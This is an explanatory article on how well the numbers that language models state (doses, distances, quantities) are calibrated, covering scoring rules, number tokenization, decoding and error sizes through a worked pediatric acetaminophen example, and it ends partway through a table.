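# Calibration of Numbers Stated by Language Models: Doses, Distances and Quantities

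## What calibration means for a stated number

When people ask a language model for a dose, distance, price or population, it usually replies with an exact figure. These figures are calibrated if the model's confidence in them matches how often they are right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Calibration differs from knowledge, because a model that gets only three questions in ten right is still calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 30%.

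### The parts of a numeric claim

Suppose someone asks a model how much intravenous acetaminophen (paracetamol) to give a six-year-old who weighs 20 kg, and it answers 300 mg every 6 hours. That matches the drug's US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, which sets 15 mg per kilogram every 6 hours for children aged 2 to 12. The answer is a numeric claim, which consists of a value, a unit, an implied precision and the condition under which it holds, and each of these can be wrong independently of the others.

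The value is 300 and the unit is milligrams. The injection contains 10 mg per millilitre, so the right volume is 30 mL, and 300 mL would contain ten times the dose. The label's boxed warning lists confusion between milligrams and millilitres first among dosing errors. The condition covers the child's weight and age, the route and the time between doses, and "300 mg" can't be judged right or wrong without it. If doses are given every 4 hours, the label's dose falls to 12.5 mg per kilogram, which is 250 mg for this child. Six doses of 300 mg would total 1,800 mg a day, above the child's daily maximum of 1,500 mg. For an adult of 50 kg or more, the six-hourly dose is 1,000 mg.

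A number's precision can imply a range even when none is stated. *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) illustrates this with the height of Mount Everest, which it gives as 8,844.43 metres. One person estimates "9km" and another "8925 metres", which is closer. But by the convention of the physical sciences, a reading has an error of plus or minus half its smallest unit. "9km" therefore means 8.5 to 9.5 km, which includes the true height, while "8925 metres" means a one-metre range that misses it by about 80 metres.

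The precision of a person's answer gives some information about their confidence and accuracy. Welsh and colleagues had 40 participants study a set of facts and then recall 20 of them. More precise answers tended to come with higher confidence (an average rank correlation of 0.42) and, more weakly, with higher accuracy (0.22). But the seven participants who always answered to the last digit had an average error of 23.3%, against 12.6% for the rest. Listeners seem to rely on precision anyway. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes an experiment in which volunteers clearly preferred the more precise advisers. A program that prints every figure to the last digit will sound confident to such listeners, whether or not that confidence is justified.

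### Confidence in answers that are right or wrong

The standard definition of calibration treats every answer as simply right or wrong. Let p be the confidence and let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a method for training models to give better confidence estimates, write the condition as

Pr(c = 1 | confidence = p) = p.

No single answer can confirm or refute this, so evaluators work with groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

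ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − mean confidence(Bₘ)|.

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)².

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the level of confidence and looks only at its order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

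AUROC = Pr(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ Pr(p_right = p_wrong).

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

An invented example shows how ECE, Brier score and AUROC can disagree. A model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Its ECE is 0.10, its Brier score is 0.245 and its AUROC is about 0.55. Replacing all 200 confidences with 65%, the overall accuracy, lowers ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.2275. But AUROC falls to 0.5, because the confidence no longer helps tell a good answer from a bad one. Finlay and colleagues warn of this weakness in ECE. Similarly, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

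This happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several confidence signals on the same 842 questions, of which about 28% had correct answers. The confidence that models stated in words had a low ECE because it clustered near that 28%; in nine of the ten test conditions it never rose above 50% after calibration. A signal based on consensus in the models' behaviour had a worse ECE, 0.070, but separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well and had the best Brier score, 0.1465. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination because it equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. For the behavioural signal, these three terms are roughly 0.008, 0.064 and 0.202. A single Brier score does not show whether a poor result comes from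 poor calibration or poor discrimination.

ECE also depends on where the bins lie. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 bins and 20. The model almost always stated one of a few confidence values, such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin edge moved many answers at once. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, it also cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore adds a signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. ECE does not measure whether a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures only that, so a model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one scores a perfect 1, however low its accuracy.

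### Why a number needs more than right or wrong

Few estimates match the true value exactly, so before applying any of these measures to a number, an evaluator has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. Evaluators usually set a tolerance band around the true value. The medical benchmark MedCalc-Bench, for instance, uses 5%.

Whether a model is calibrated depends on the band, the margin of error within which an answer counts as correct. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence, whose errors are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 900%. With a band of 10%, eight answers count as correct and the model is perfectly calibrated. With a band of 5%, five do, and the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. With a band of 1%, the gap is 60 points. The answers are the same in each case, so "80% sure" has no definite meaning for a number unless the question specifies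 the band.

Whatever the band, the error of 900% counts no more than the error of 12%. For a dose, this discards important information. An order-of-magnitude error, wrong by a factor of about ten or more, puts the child's dose at 3,000 mg, an excess of 2,700 mg, which is as much as 300 separate errors of 3% combined. Such errors are also easy to make. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* lists misplaced decimal points as a cause of tenfold dosing errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) lists others that come purely from how a number is written. Readers mistake "1.0 mg" for 10 mg and ".5 mg" for 5 mg, and when the number and unit run together, as in "10mg", they may read the m as one or two zeros. Misread units can cause even larger errors. According to ISMP Canada's *ISMPC List of Dangerous Abbreviations*, mistaking the symbol for microgram for "mg" leads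 to a thousandfold overdose.

A stated number can also be too low or too high, and a right-or-wrong score treats both errors the same. Too little acetaminophen may leave a child in pain or with a fever, while too much can cause liver failure.

### Scoring an interval

A model can express its uncertainty about a quantity directly by giving an interval, a low value L and a high value U that contain the true value y with a given probability. That probability is the nominal level, written 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Coverage is the share of questions on which the true value does fall inside:

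coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For 90% intervals it should come out near 90%. Less means overconfidence, and more means the intervals are wider than they need be.

A model can reach its target coverage with uninformative intervals. For example, it can reach exactly 90% by answering "zero to a trillion" nine times in ten and "zero to zero" the tenth time. Coverage should therefore be assessed together with sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, usually measured by their mean width U − L. Sharpness alone is an even worse measure, because a model can maximize it by always answering with a single point, even if that point is wrong.

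The interval score, or Winkler score, puts the two together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for COVID-19 forecasts:

IS = (U − L) + (2/α)(L − y) × 1{y < L} + (2/α)(y − U) × 1{y > U}.

The first term is the width of the interval. The other two penalize a true value that falls below or above it, in proportion to the distance. A lower score is better.

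At the 90% level, 2/α is 20. If the true value is 26, the interval 10 to 20 has a width of 10 and misses by 6, so it scores 10 + 20 × 6 = 130. The interval 5 to 30 contains the true value, so its score is its width, 25. If the true value is 14, both intervals contain it, and the narrow one has the better (lower) score, 10 against 25. If 26 and 14 were the only possible values, the narrow interval would have the better average score as long as the true value was 26 in fewer than one in eight questions.

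The factor 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval, determines where the best interval ends. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, but it also removes 20 if the true value lies beyond the new end. Raising it therefore reduces the expected penalty as long as the chance of a value above the interval exceeds 1 in 20, and the same holds for lowering the bottom end. The best interval a model can state leaves a 5% probability on each side, which makes it the central 90% interval of the model's real uncertainty.

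*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports this score alongside coverage in FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimation questions. At the 99% level the factor is 200, so the miss of 6 units adds 1,200 to the score instead of 120. Scores from different confidence levels are therefore not comparable, and a few bad misses can make up most of an average. The total also doesn't show whether a model lost points because its intervals were wide or because they missed the true value, so it helps to report coverage and mean width as well.

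### Scoring one limit or a whole distribution

Sometimes only one limit matters, such as a ceiling that the true value should exceed no more than 5% of the time. That is a quantile: the quantile at level τ is the value q that the truth falls below with probability τ. Its score is the pinball loss, which *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) gives under the name of quantile score:

pinball = (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y).

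At τ = 0.95, each unit by which the limit falls short of the truth adds 0.95 to the loss, and each unit by which it overshoots adds 0.05. Because of this 19 to 1 ratio, the expected loss is lowest when the limit is at the 95% point. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions are weighted equally, and the loss is half the absolute error. The loss tests only one point of the model's uncertainty, so a model can place its 95% limit well and still place its median badly.

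The interval score consists of two pinball losses, one for each end of the interval. For the interval 10 to 20 and a true value of 26, the loss is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 at the 5% end and 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 at the 95% end. Their sum is 6.5, and multiplying it by 2/α gives 130 again. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), on financial risk, defines the interval score as the sum without the multiplication, so the same forecast scores 6.5 there and 130 in the notation of Bracher and colleagues. Published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same definition.

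A model can also state a complete probability distribution, for example a bell curve with a given centre and spread. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far that distribution lies from the true value. If F(x) is the probability the model gives to values up to x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, interpret CRPS as the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the true value is at or below a threshold x, added up over all thresholds. CRPS also equals the average distance between a random draw from the distribution and the true value, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the distribution.

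If the true value is 26, a model that answers only "15" has a CRPS of 11, which is its absolute error. A model that puts half its probability on 10 and half on 20 also has a mean of 15 and an average error of 11, but its CRPS is 11 − 2.5 = 8.5 because the score gives it credit for spreading its probability.

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a software package for scoring forecasts, notes that CRPS can penalise extreme mispredictions only lightly. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, imposes an infinite penalty on a model that gave the true outcome no probability. Bracher and colleagues construct a case in which this score and the weighted interval score, an approximation of CRPS built from many intervals, rank two forecasts differently. One forecast centres on 60 with a wide spread and the other on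 80 with a narrower one, and the true count is 190. The first does better on the logarithmic score because it gave 190 slightly more probability, while the second does better on the weighted interval score because it came closer. For a hospital planning beds, the second forecast was arguably more useful, though both were far too low.

### Quantities that span many magnitudes

The interval score, the pinball loss and CRPS are all in the units of the quantity, so averaging them across milligrams and kilometres is meaningless. Even within one unit, the largest quantities dominate the average. A 10% error is 40,000 km on a distance of 400,000 km but half a kilometre on a 5 km walk, so one question about the distance to the Moon would outweigh thousands about walking distances. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models state whole distributions, addresses this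 by dividing each model's CRPS by that of a simple baseline.

The more common remedy is to take logarithms of both the prediction and the truth before scoring. The error then becomes |log(prediction / truth)|, which depends only on the ratio. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that this error closely approximates a symmetric percentage error even when the two values differ by a factor of two or three. On European COVID-19 data, scoring on the log scale changed the ranking of forecasting models.

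Zeros have no logarithm, so evaluators add a small constant, whose size affects the result. Taking logarithms of the finished scores instead of the values can favour overconfident models. Dividing the error by the true value, as percentage errors do, is not generally safe either. Suppose the truth is 300 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. Answering 300 gives an expected relative error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and answering 100 gives 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4. The percentage error favours 100, the less likely answer, because it is smaller, whereas the logarithmic error favours 300.

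For a dose, however, a logarithmic scale can make an important error look small. Stating 400 mg instead of 300 mg is an error of 0.12 in powers of ten, but it exceeds the child's maximum single dose by a third. An estimate of the number of ants on Earth that is off by a factor of ten has an error of 1, eight times as large, but harms nobody. FermiEval rounds answers to whole powers of ten, which makes 400 mg and 3,000 mg the same answer. The logarithm also treats 30 mg and 3,000 mg as equally far from 300 mg. Bosse and colleagues noticed a related effect in epidemic forecasts, where a logarithmic scale reduced the penalty for overshooting a peak.

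### Honest uncertainty and harm

Several of these scores share a property called propriety. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution Q can expect no better score from stating any other distribution P:

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q),

where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for stating P when the truth follows Q. If only Q itself achieves the minimum, the rule is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

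The Brier score shows why it works. If an answer is right with probability q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model's choice of p doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. With q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Under the plain distance |p − c|, the average penalties are 0.42 and 0.30, so the model scores better by overstating its confidence. CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The interval score and the pinball loss are proper for the quantiles they test. ECE, AUROC and coverage don't ensure that honest reports score best, as the constant 65% and the trillion-wide intervals show.

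Tolerance bands can undo propriety without anyone noticing. For some years an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention credited all the probability that a forecast placed within a set distance of the truth. Bracher and colleagues point out that this is improper. Say a forecaster thinks 9, 10 and 11 equally likely and the band is one unit either way. The honest forecast gets full credit only if the answer is 10, and two-thirds otherwise. A forecast of 10 with complete certainty gets full credit every time. (Asking a model how likely its single answer is to fall within the band, and applying the Brier score to that, remains proper.)

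A proper scoring rule does not by itself make a language model honest if the model was never trained on it. It does make comparisons between models fair, because misstating uncertainty cannot improve a model's expected score. The choice of rule still matters. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. They add that proper scores cannot assess the tails of a distribution, its extreme values, which is a problem when the main worry is a rare tenfold error.

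Harm is also a separate question. Three hypothetical models each answer the question about the 20 kg child ten times. The first outputs 240 mg every time. The second outputs 300 mg nine times and 3,000 mg once. The third outputs 300 mg nine times and 30 mg once.

| Measure | Always 240 mg | One answer of 3,000 mg | One answer of 30 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers within 5% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Mean absolute error | 60 mg | 270 mg | 27 mg |
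| Mean error in powers of ten | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The second and third models score equally on the tolerance band, far better than the first. On the logarithmic scale, all three score almost the same. Only the absolute error marks out the second model as the worst, and its one bad answer is twice the child's maximum for a whole day. The absolute error catches this only because overdoses are larger numbers than underdoses. For a drug that is more dangerous when too little is given, it would penalize the safer mistakes more heavily.

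Evaluators can choose scores that reflect how much harm different errors do. Waghmare and Ziegel describe weighted versions of CRPS that count some regions of the scale more heavily than others, and scoring rules for yes-or-no outcomes that reflect how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the other. Bracher and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on how much different errors harm the people who use the forecasts. The weights have to come from outside the statistics. For acetaminophen, the label gives an obvious threshold of 75 mg per kilogram a day for this child, while the threshold for an infant under two should be 60 mg per kilogram.

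## How a language model produces a number and a probability for it

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it adds one token to the text. A figure such as "300 mg" therefore takes several steps, and the probability of the whole figure can be much lower than that of any single token in it.

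### How numbers split into tokens

A tokenizer, a separate program, converts text into tokens and back. Some tokenizers give each digit its own token, so "300" takes three tokens. Others have a token for every number of up to three digits, so "300" takes one. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, list Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen as using single-digit tokens, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-R1 as using multi-digit tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight models also have tokens for all one-, two- and three-digit numbers. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) inferred how two Claude models split numbers by lengthening a number one digit at a time. The token count rose at the 1st, 4th and 7th digits and so on, which fits groups of three from the left.

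Grouping digits from the left splits 3000 into "300" and "0". A token's place value then depends on the length of the number, as *IGC* (2025) points out for Llama 3.1. The token "300" means three hundred on its own but three thousand when followed by "0". Adding a comma aligns the groups from the right, so "3,000" becomes "3", a comma and "000". In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic when commas forced this grouping.

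### From single digits to a whole number

The program that runs the model can take the most probable token each time, which is greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. After each token, the model computes new probabilities given everything written so far. The probability of a whole number is the product of these steps, including the last one, where the number ends:

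P(number) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(stop | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ).

Suppose a model with single-digit tokens begins its answer with "5" with probability 0.95. After "5" it gives "0" a probability of 0.6, and after "50" it gives stopping a probability of 0.7. The number 50 then has a probability of

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40,

although the first digit looked nearly certain. Another 0.17 goes to longer numbers that begin with "50", such as 500 or 50.5. Answers that begin with "5" but not "50", such as 5 or 55, get 0.38, and everything else gets 0.05.

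Without the last factor the product is 0.57, which is only the probability that the answer begins with "50". *LLM Processes* (2024), a method for getting whole distributions out of language models, adds an end marker to every value so that the probability of 12 doesn't also include 120 to 129, 1200 to 1299 and so on. In ordinary prose the end of a number is harder to identify, since a full stop after "50" may end the sentence or start a decimal.

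The stopping step also determines the number's size. The numbers 5, 50 and 500 start with the same digit and differ only in how many digits follow. For a model that groups digits from the left, a dose of 300 mg and a tenfold overdose written "3000 mg" begin with the same token, "300". If the model then gives "0" a probability of 1%, there is a 1% chance that the dose will be at least ten times as large, however confident the model was in "300". Padding numbers with leading zeros avoids this, but numbers in ordinary text aren't padded. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses padding, so 0300 and 3000 differ from the first digit and every number has the same length.

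Greedy decoding does not always print the most probable number. Suppose a model with single-digit tokens gives 30 a probability of 0.45, 28 a probability of 0.15, and 25, 26, 27 and 29 a probability of 0.10 each. The twenties add up to 0.55, so the first digit is "2" and the model prints 28, which is a third as probable as 30. If each number were a single token, greedy decoding would print 30. Greedy decoding can also hide uncertainty. In the earlier example, it prints 50 every time because each chosen token has a probability above one half, even though the whole number has a probability of only 0.40.

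The exact probability of a number is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of writing it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, added the probabilities of two forms of each whole number up to 100, with and without a leading space, in 18 families of open models. A full count would also include forms such as "50.0" and "fifty". The probability that an answer falls within a tolerance band is the sum of the probabilities of all the numbers in the band. A band of 5% around 300 mg includes every value from 285 to 315 mg.

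*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that neither the basic stage of training nor later tuning on human preferences requires a model's probability for an answer to match how often it is right. In the basic stage, a model is penalized according to the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If that token is "300", probability placed on "299" doesn't reduce the penalty any more than probability placed on "900". A figure that many texts repeat will get a high probability whether or not it is correct.

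### What the model has computed before the first digit

A number's size becomes clear only as its digits are written, but the model may have computed it earlier. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested this with probes. A probe is a small network trained to predict something from a larger model's hidden states, the internal values that model computes as it processes text. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, which treats each digit as a separate token, tens of thousands of artificial time series and recorded its hidden states just before it wrote the next value. They also sampled 100 answers from the model for each series.

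The probes predicted the order of magnitude of the model's answer with more than 90% accuracy. On series with values between −1 and 1, their mean squared error was 0.006 for the mean of the model's answers and 0.015 for its greedy answer. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the greedy answer is harder to predict because it is a by-product of digit-by-digit decoding, as with 28 and 30 above.

Other probes predicted quantiles of the model's answers, and so gave intervals without sampling. Their 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's answers, depending on the scale of the data, and their 50% intervals contained 48% to 53%.

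This coverage measures how often the intervals contain the model's own answers, not the true values. If a model's answers cluster tightly around a wrong number, a perfect probe will return a narrow interval around that number. Measured against the true next values, the probe for the mean had an error of 0.0562 and the mean of the model's answers had an error of 0.0555, so the two were about equally accurate. The probes can therefore predict what a model will write and how much its answers would vary, but not whether those answers are true.

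Time series are also a favourable case because the earlier values suggest the size of the next one. After 8,120 and 8,340, for example, the next value is probably in the thousands too. The model has no such hint when it must recall a dose or a population, and Piskorz and colleagues did not test that. Even between time series, the probes transferred unevenly. The 90% intervals from probes trained on artificial data contained only 67.7% of the model's answers on real data, compared with 88.5% for probes trained on the real datasets.

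Exact digits may be harder to read in advance than size. Baeumel and colleagues trained far smaller models to add three-digit numbers and write the sum one digit at a time. The models they probed got every test sum right. But just before the answer began, a simple probe could identify the second digit only 29% of the time and the third 13% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. The training objective at that point rewards only the first digit, so the models had little reason to work out the rest. (Probes can miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form.)

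### Where uncertainty can show

Users rarely have access to hidden states. They can look for uncertainty in five other places.

| Signal | How to get it | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read them during generation, if the provider exposes them | How likely this exact wording was, given the text before it |
| Spread over repeated samples | Ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero | How much the printed number varies |
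| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Another number that the model generates as text |
| Interval | Ask for a low and a high value | Two more generated numbers |
| Hedging words | Look for "about", "probably" or "unlikely" | The model's choice of words, which has no fixed probability |

Stated confidence takes one response and no special access, while sampling multiplies the computation by the number of samples, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). The methods also often give different results, partly because each has several versions. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) measures token confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and leaves out the stopping step. For the "50" example this gives √(0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.75, while the probability of the complete number is 0.40. Such choices may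 help explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) showed that the method of measurement can change which one looks better, even when the answers are identical.

The usual measure of agreement between samples is the share that give the most common answer. This works poorly for numbers because it ignores how far apart the answers are. If ten samples all differ but lie between 291 and 309, agreement is only 10%, although every one is within 5% of 300. If nine samples are 300 and one is 3,000, agreement is 90%, although one answer is ten times the others. For quantities, the spread of the samples is more informative than the number of exact matches.

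### How written reasoning hides uncertainty

Many models now write out a long calculation before they give a figure. In a test of arithmetic problems, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an average of 3,779 tokens per addition from GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and 21 at its lowest. The probability of the final number depends on the calculation that precedes it. Once a model has written "15 mg per kg × 20 kg =", "300" is almost certain to follow. If it has mistakenly written "150 mg per kg", "3,000" is almost certain to follow. Any uncertainty about the dose would therefore appear in the probabilities of "15" and "150" at the earlier step, rather than in the probability of the final number.

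In full, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning r that the model might have written:

P(300 | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(300 | question, r).

The token probabilities of the printed figure give only the last factor, for the one line of reasoning that the model wrote. Repeated sampling estimates the whole sum. If six responses in ten use 15 mg per kg and four use 150, each final number may have a token probability of 0.99, but only 60% of the responses give 300.

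*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on maths problems with five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% of the problems correctly on GSMHard, the hardest of the three test sets. The average probability of its answer tokens had an expected calibration error of 0.62, which fits a typical confidence of about 97%. Averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning, lowered the error to 0.46, which is still very large. The whole-response average did better in all 15 combinations of model and test set, because token probabilities tended to drift upwards in responses that ended correctly and downwards in the others.

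Ma and colleagues also tried showing the model its own answer and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" as its next word. This gave an error of 0.33 on the same problems. A method that randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answer's probabilities change had an error of 0.15, but it needs several extra passes through the model, and the researchers tuned it separately for each model and test set.

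### Confidence in words

When a model answers "90% sure", it produces the "90" in the same way as any other number, so it need not match the probability of the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that slightly different prompt templates produced confidence scores that barely correlated with each other. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites evidence that models compute a confidence while answering and later retrieve it, and that this confidence contains information the token probabilities lack.

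Hedging words are harder still to turn into a probability. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions. The models gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models, so "unlikely" may stand for different probabilities in different models.

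### When the prompt gives the probabilities

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) tested token probabilities in cases where the right probability is known. In one prompt, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model supplies the colour. A calibrated model should give "red" a probability of 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Other prompts described similar situations, such as lightning striking one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, or asked for a number drawn uniformly at random from a short interval.

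On the marbles and the word problems, all 12 models were further from the right probabilities than a simple rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option. Irrelevant details also affected the results. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first colour mentioned and Llama-3.1-8B the second. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. In models without instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, calibration on the marbles was worse when one number was much more common in ordinary text than the other. Tuning weakened or reversed this pattern in most models, but it also concentrated their probabilities too heavily on one option.

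Predicting the marble's colour is a different problem from predicting a dose. The marble could be either colour, and the prompt contains everything needed to work out the chances. A child's correct dose is a single value, and the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's information. A model with complete information about doses should give the correct dose a probability near 1 and still give "red" 50.2%. A model might handle the marbles perfectly and be far too confident about doses, or answer "red" almost every time and still have well-calibrated confidence in the facts it recalls. Lovering and colleagues also assume that the probability of the next word should match the chances described in the text, but choosing red is reasonable for a model meant to give its single best guess.

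Newer models still fail to sample correctly from a requested distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini and Qwen3 models could describe the distribution correctly in their reasoning but could not draw numbers from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that an instruction stating the target distribution could make the sampling less accurate. For a target split of 70 to 30, the odds between the top two options were about 665 to 1 without the instruction and about 2.5 million to 1 with it.

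Ansari's exact calculations suggest that instruction tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer numbers. In all 15 pairs of models compared, the tuned version spread its probability less evenly than the untuned one when asked for a random number. For a number from 1 to 30, the untuned Gemma 3 4B spread its probability fairly evenly, while the tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. The most likely number varied between tuned models, and the untuned version's probabilities did not predict it. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and picking a random number is different from recalling a fact. But the Gemma result shows that a model can produce a number with near certainty when nothing in the request favours that number.

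## What kinds of numeric error models make, and how large they are

A wrong figure from a language model may be off by 1% or by a factor of a thousand, depending largely on the cause. An arithmetic slip often leaves the answer close to the correct value, whereas a misplaced decimal point changes it by a factor of ten or more. Few studies measure how large the errors are. Most count wrong answers, and some also sort them by cause.

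### Causes of error and their typical sizes

Arithmetic errors often change only one digit of the answer, and not always the last one. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of the errors were multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit. For example, if the sum is 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, a model is more likely to print 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. An answer of 823 is off by 1.2%, and 633 is off by 24%. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in sums of 20 numbers.

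Levy and Geva think this happens because the models represent numbers digit by digit. Their probes that read each digit separately reconstructed 91% of numbers from Llama's hidden states, but a probe for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Noise in one stored digit would turn 833 into 823 or 633, rather than produce the near misses expected from noise in a stored quantity. When Levy and Geva shifted one stored digit by five, the model printed exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, so it may also use other representations.

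A wrong coefficient often causes a moderate error. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical calculations, gives the example of the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates kidney function. The formula multiplies the result by 0.85 for women, and leaving this out makes the estimate 18% too high. Choosing the wrong formula can cause a larger or smaller error, depending on the patient.

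A model may also take a real value from the wrong place in a document, such as yesterday's blood test instead of today's. The input is wrong by the difference between the two readings, which may be tiny in a stable patient and large in one who is getting worse. A reviewer may miss this mistake because the number does appear in the document. A formula that uses the wrong input can enlarge or shrink the error. Body mass index, for example, divides weight by the square of height, so a height that is 10% too large makes the index 17% too low.

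Unit mistakes multiply a value by a fixed factor, which is 2.2 when a model reads pounds as kilograms. If a 20 kg child's weight is given as 44 lb and the model reads it as 44 kg, the acetaminophen label's 15 mg per kilogram gives a dose of 660 mg instead of 300 mg. The factor can be much larger for other units. Wang and colleagues describe a creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre that is entered into a formula as 134 milligrams per decilitre. The correct value is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so the input is 88 times too large.

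Misplacing a decimal point by one place makes a number wrong by a factor of ten, and misplacing it by two places makes it wrong by a factor of a hundred. The error in an invented figure has no typical size. The figure may be close to the truth if the model has learned the usual range for such quantities, but this is not guaranteed.

### Why average error and accuracy hide the worst answers

The following invented example combines these causes in 1,000 answers to dosing questions, with every error on the high side.

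| Cause | Answers | Error in each | Contribution to the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 800 | 0% | 0 |
| Slip in the last digits | 100 | 1% | 0.10 points |
| Wrong coefficient | 50 | 15% | 0.75 points |
| Value from the wrong place | 30 | 30% | 0.90 points |
| Pounds read as kilograms | 12 | 120% | 1.44 points |
| Decimal point one place off | 6 | 900% | 5.40 points |
| Invented figure, 50 times too large | 2 | 4,900% | 9.80 points |

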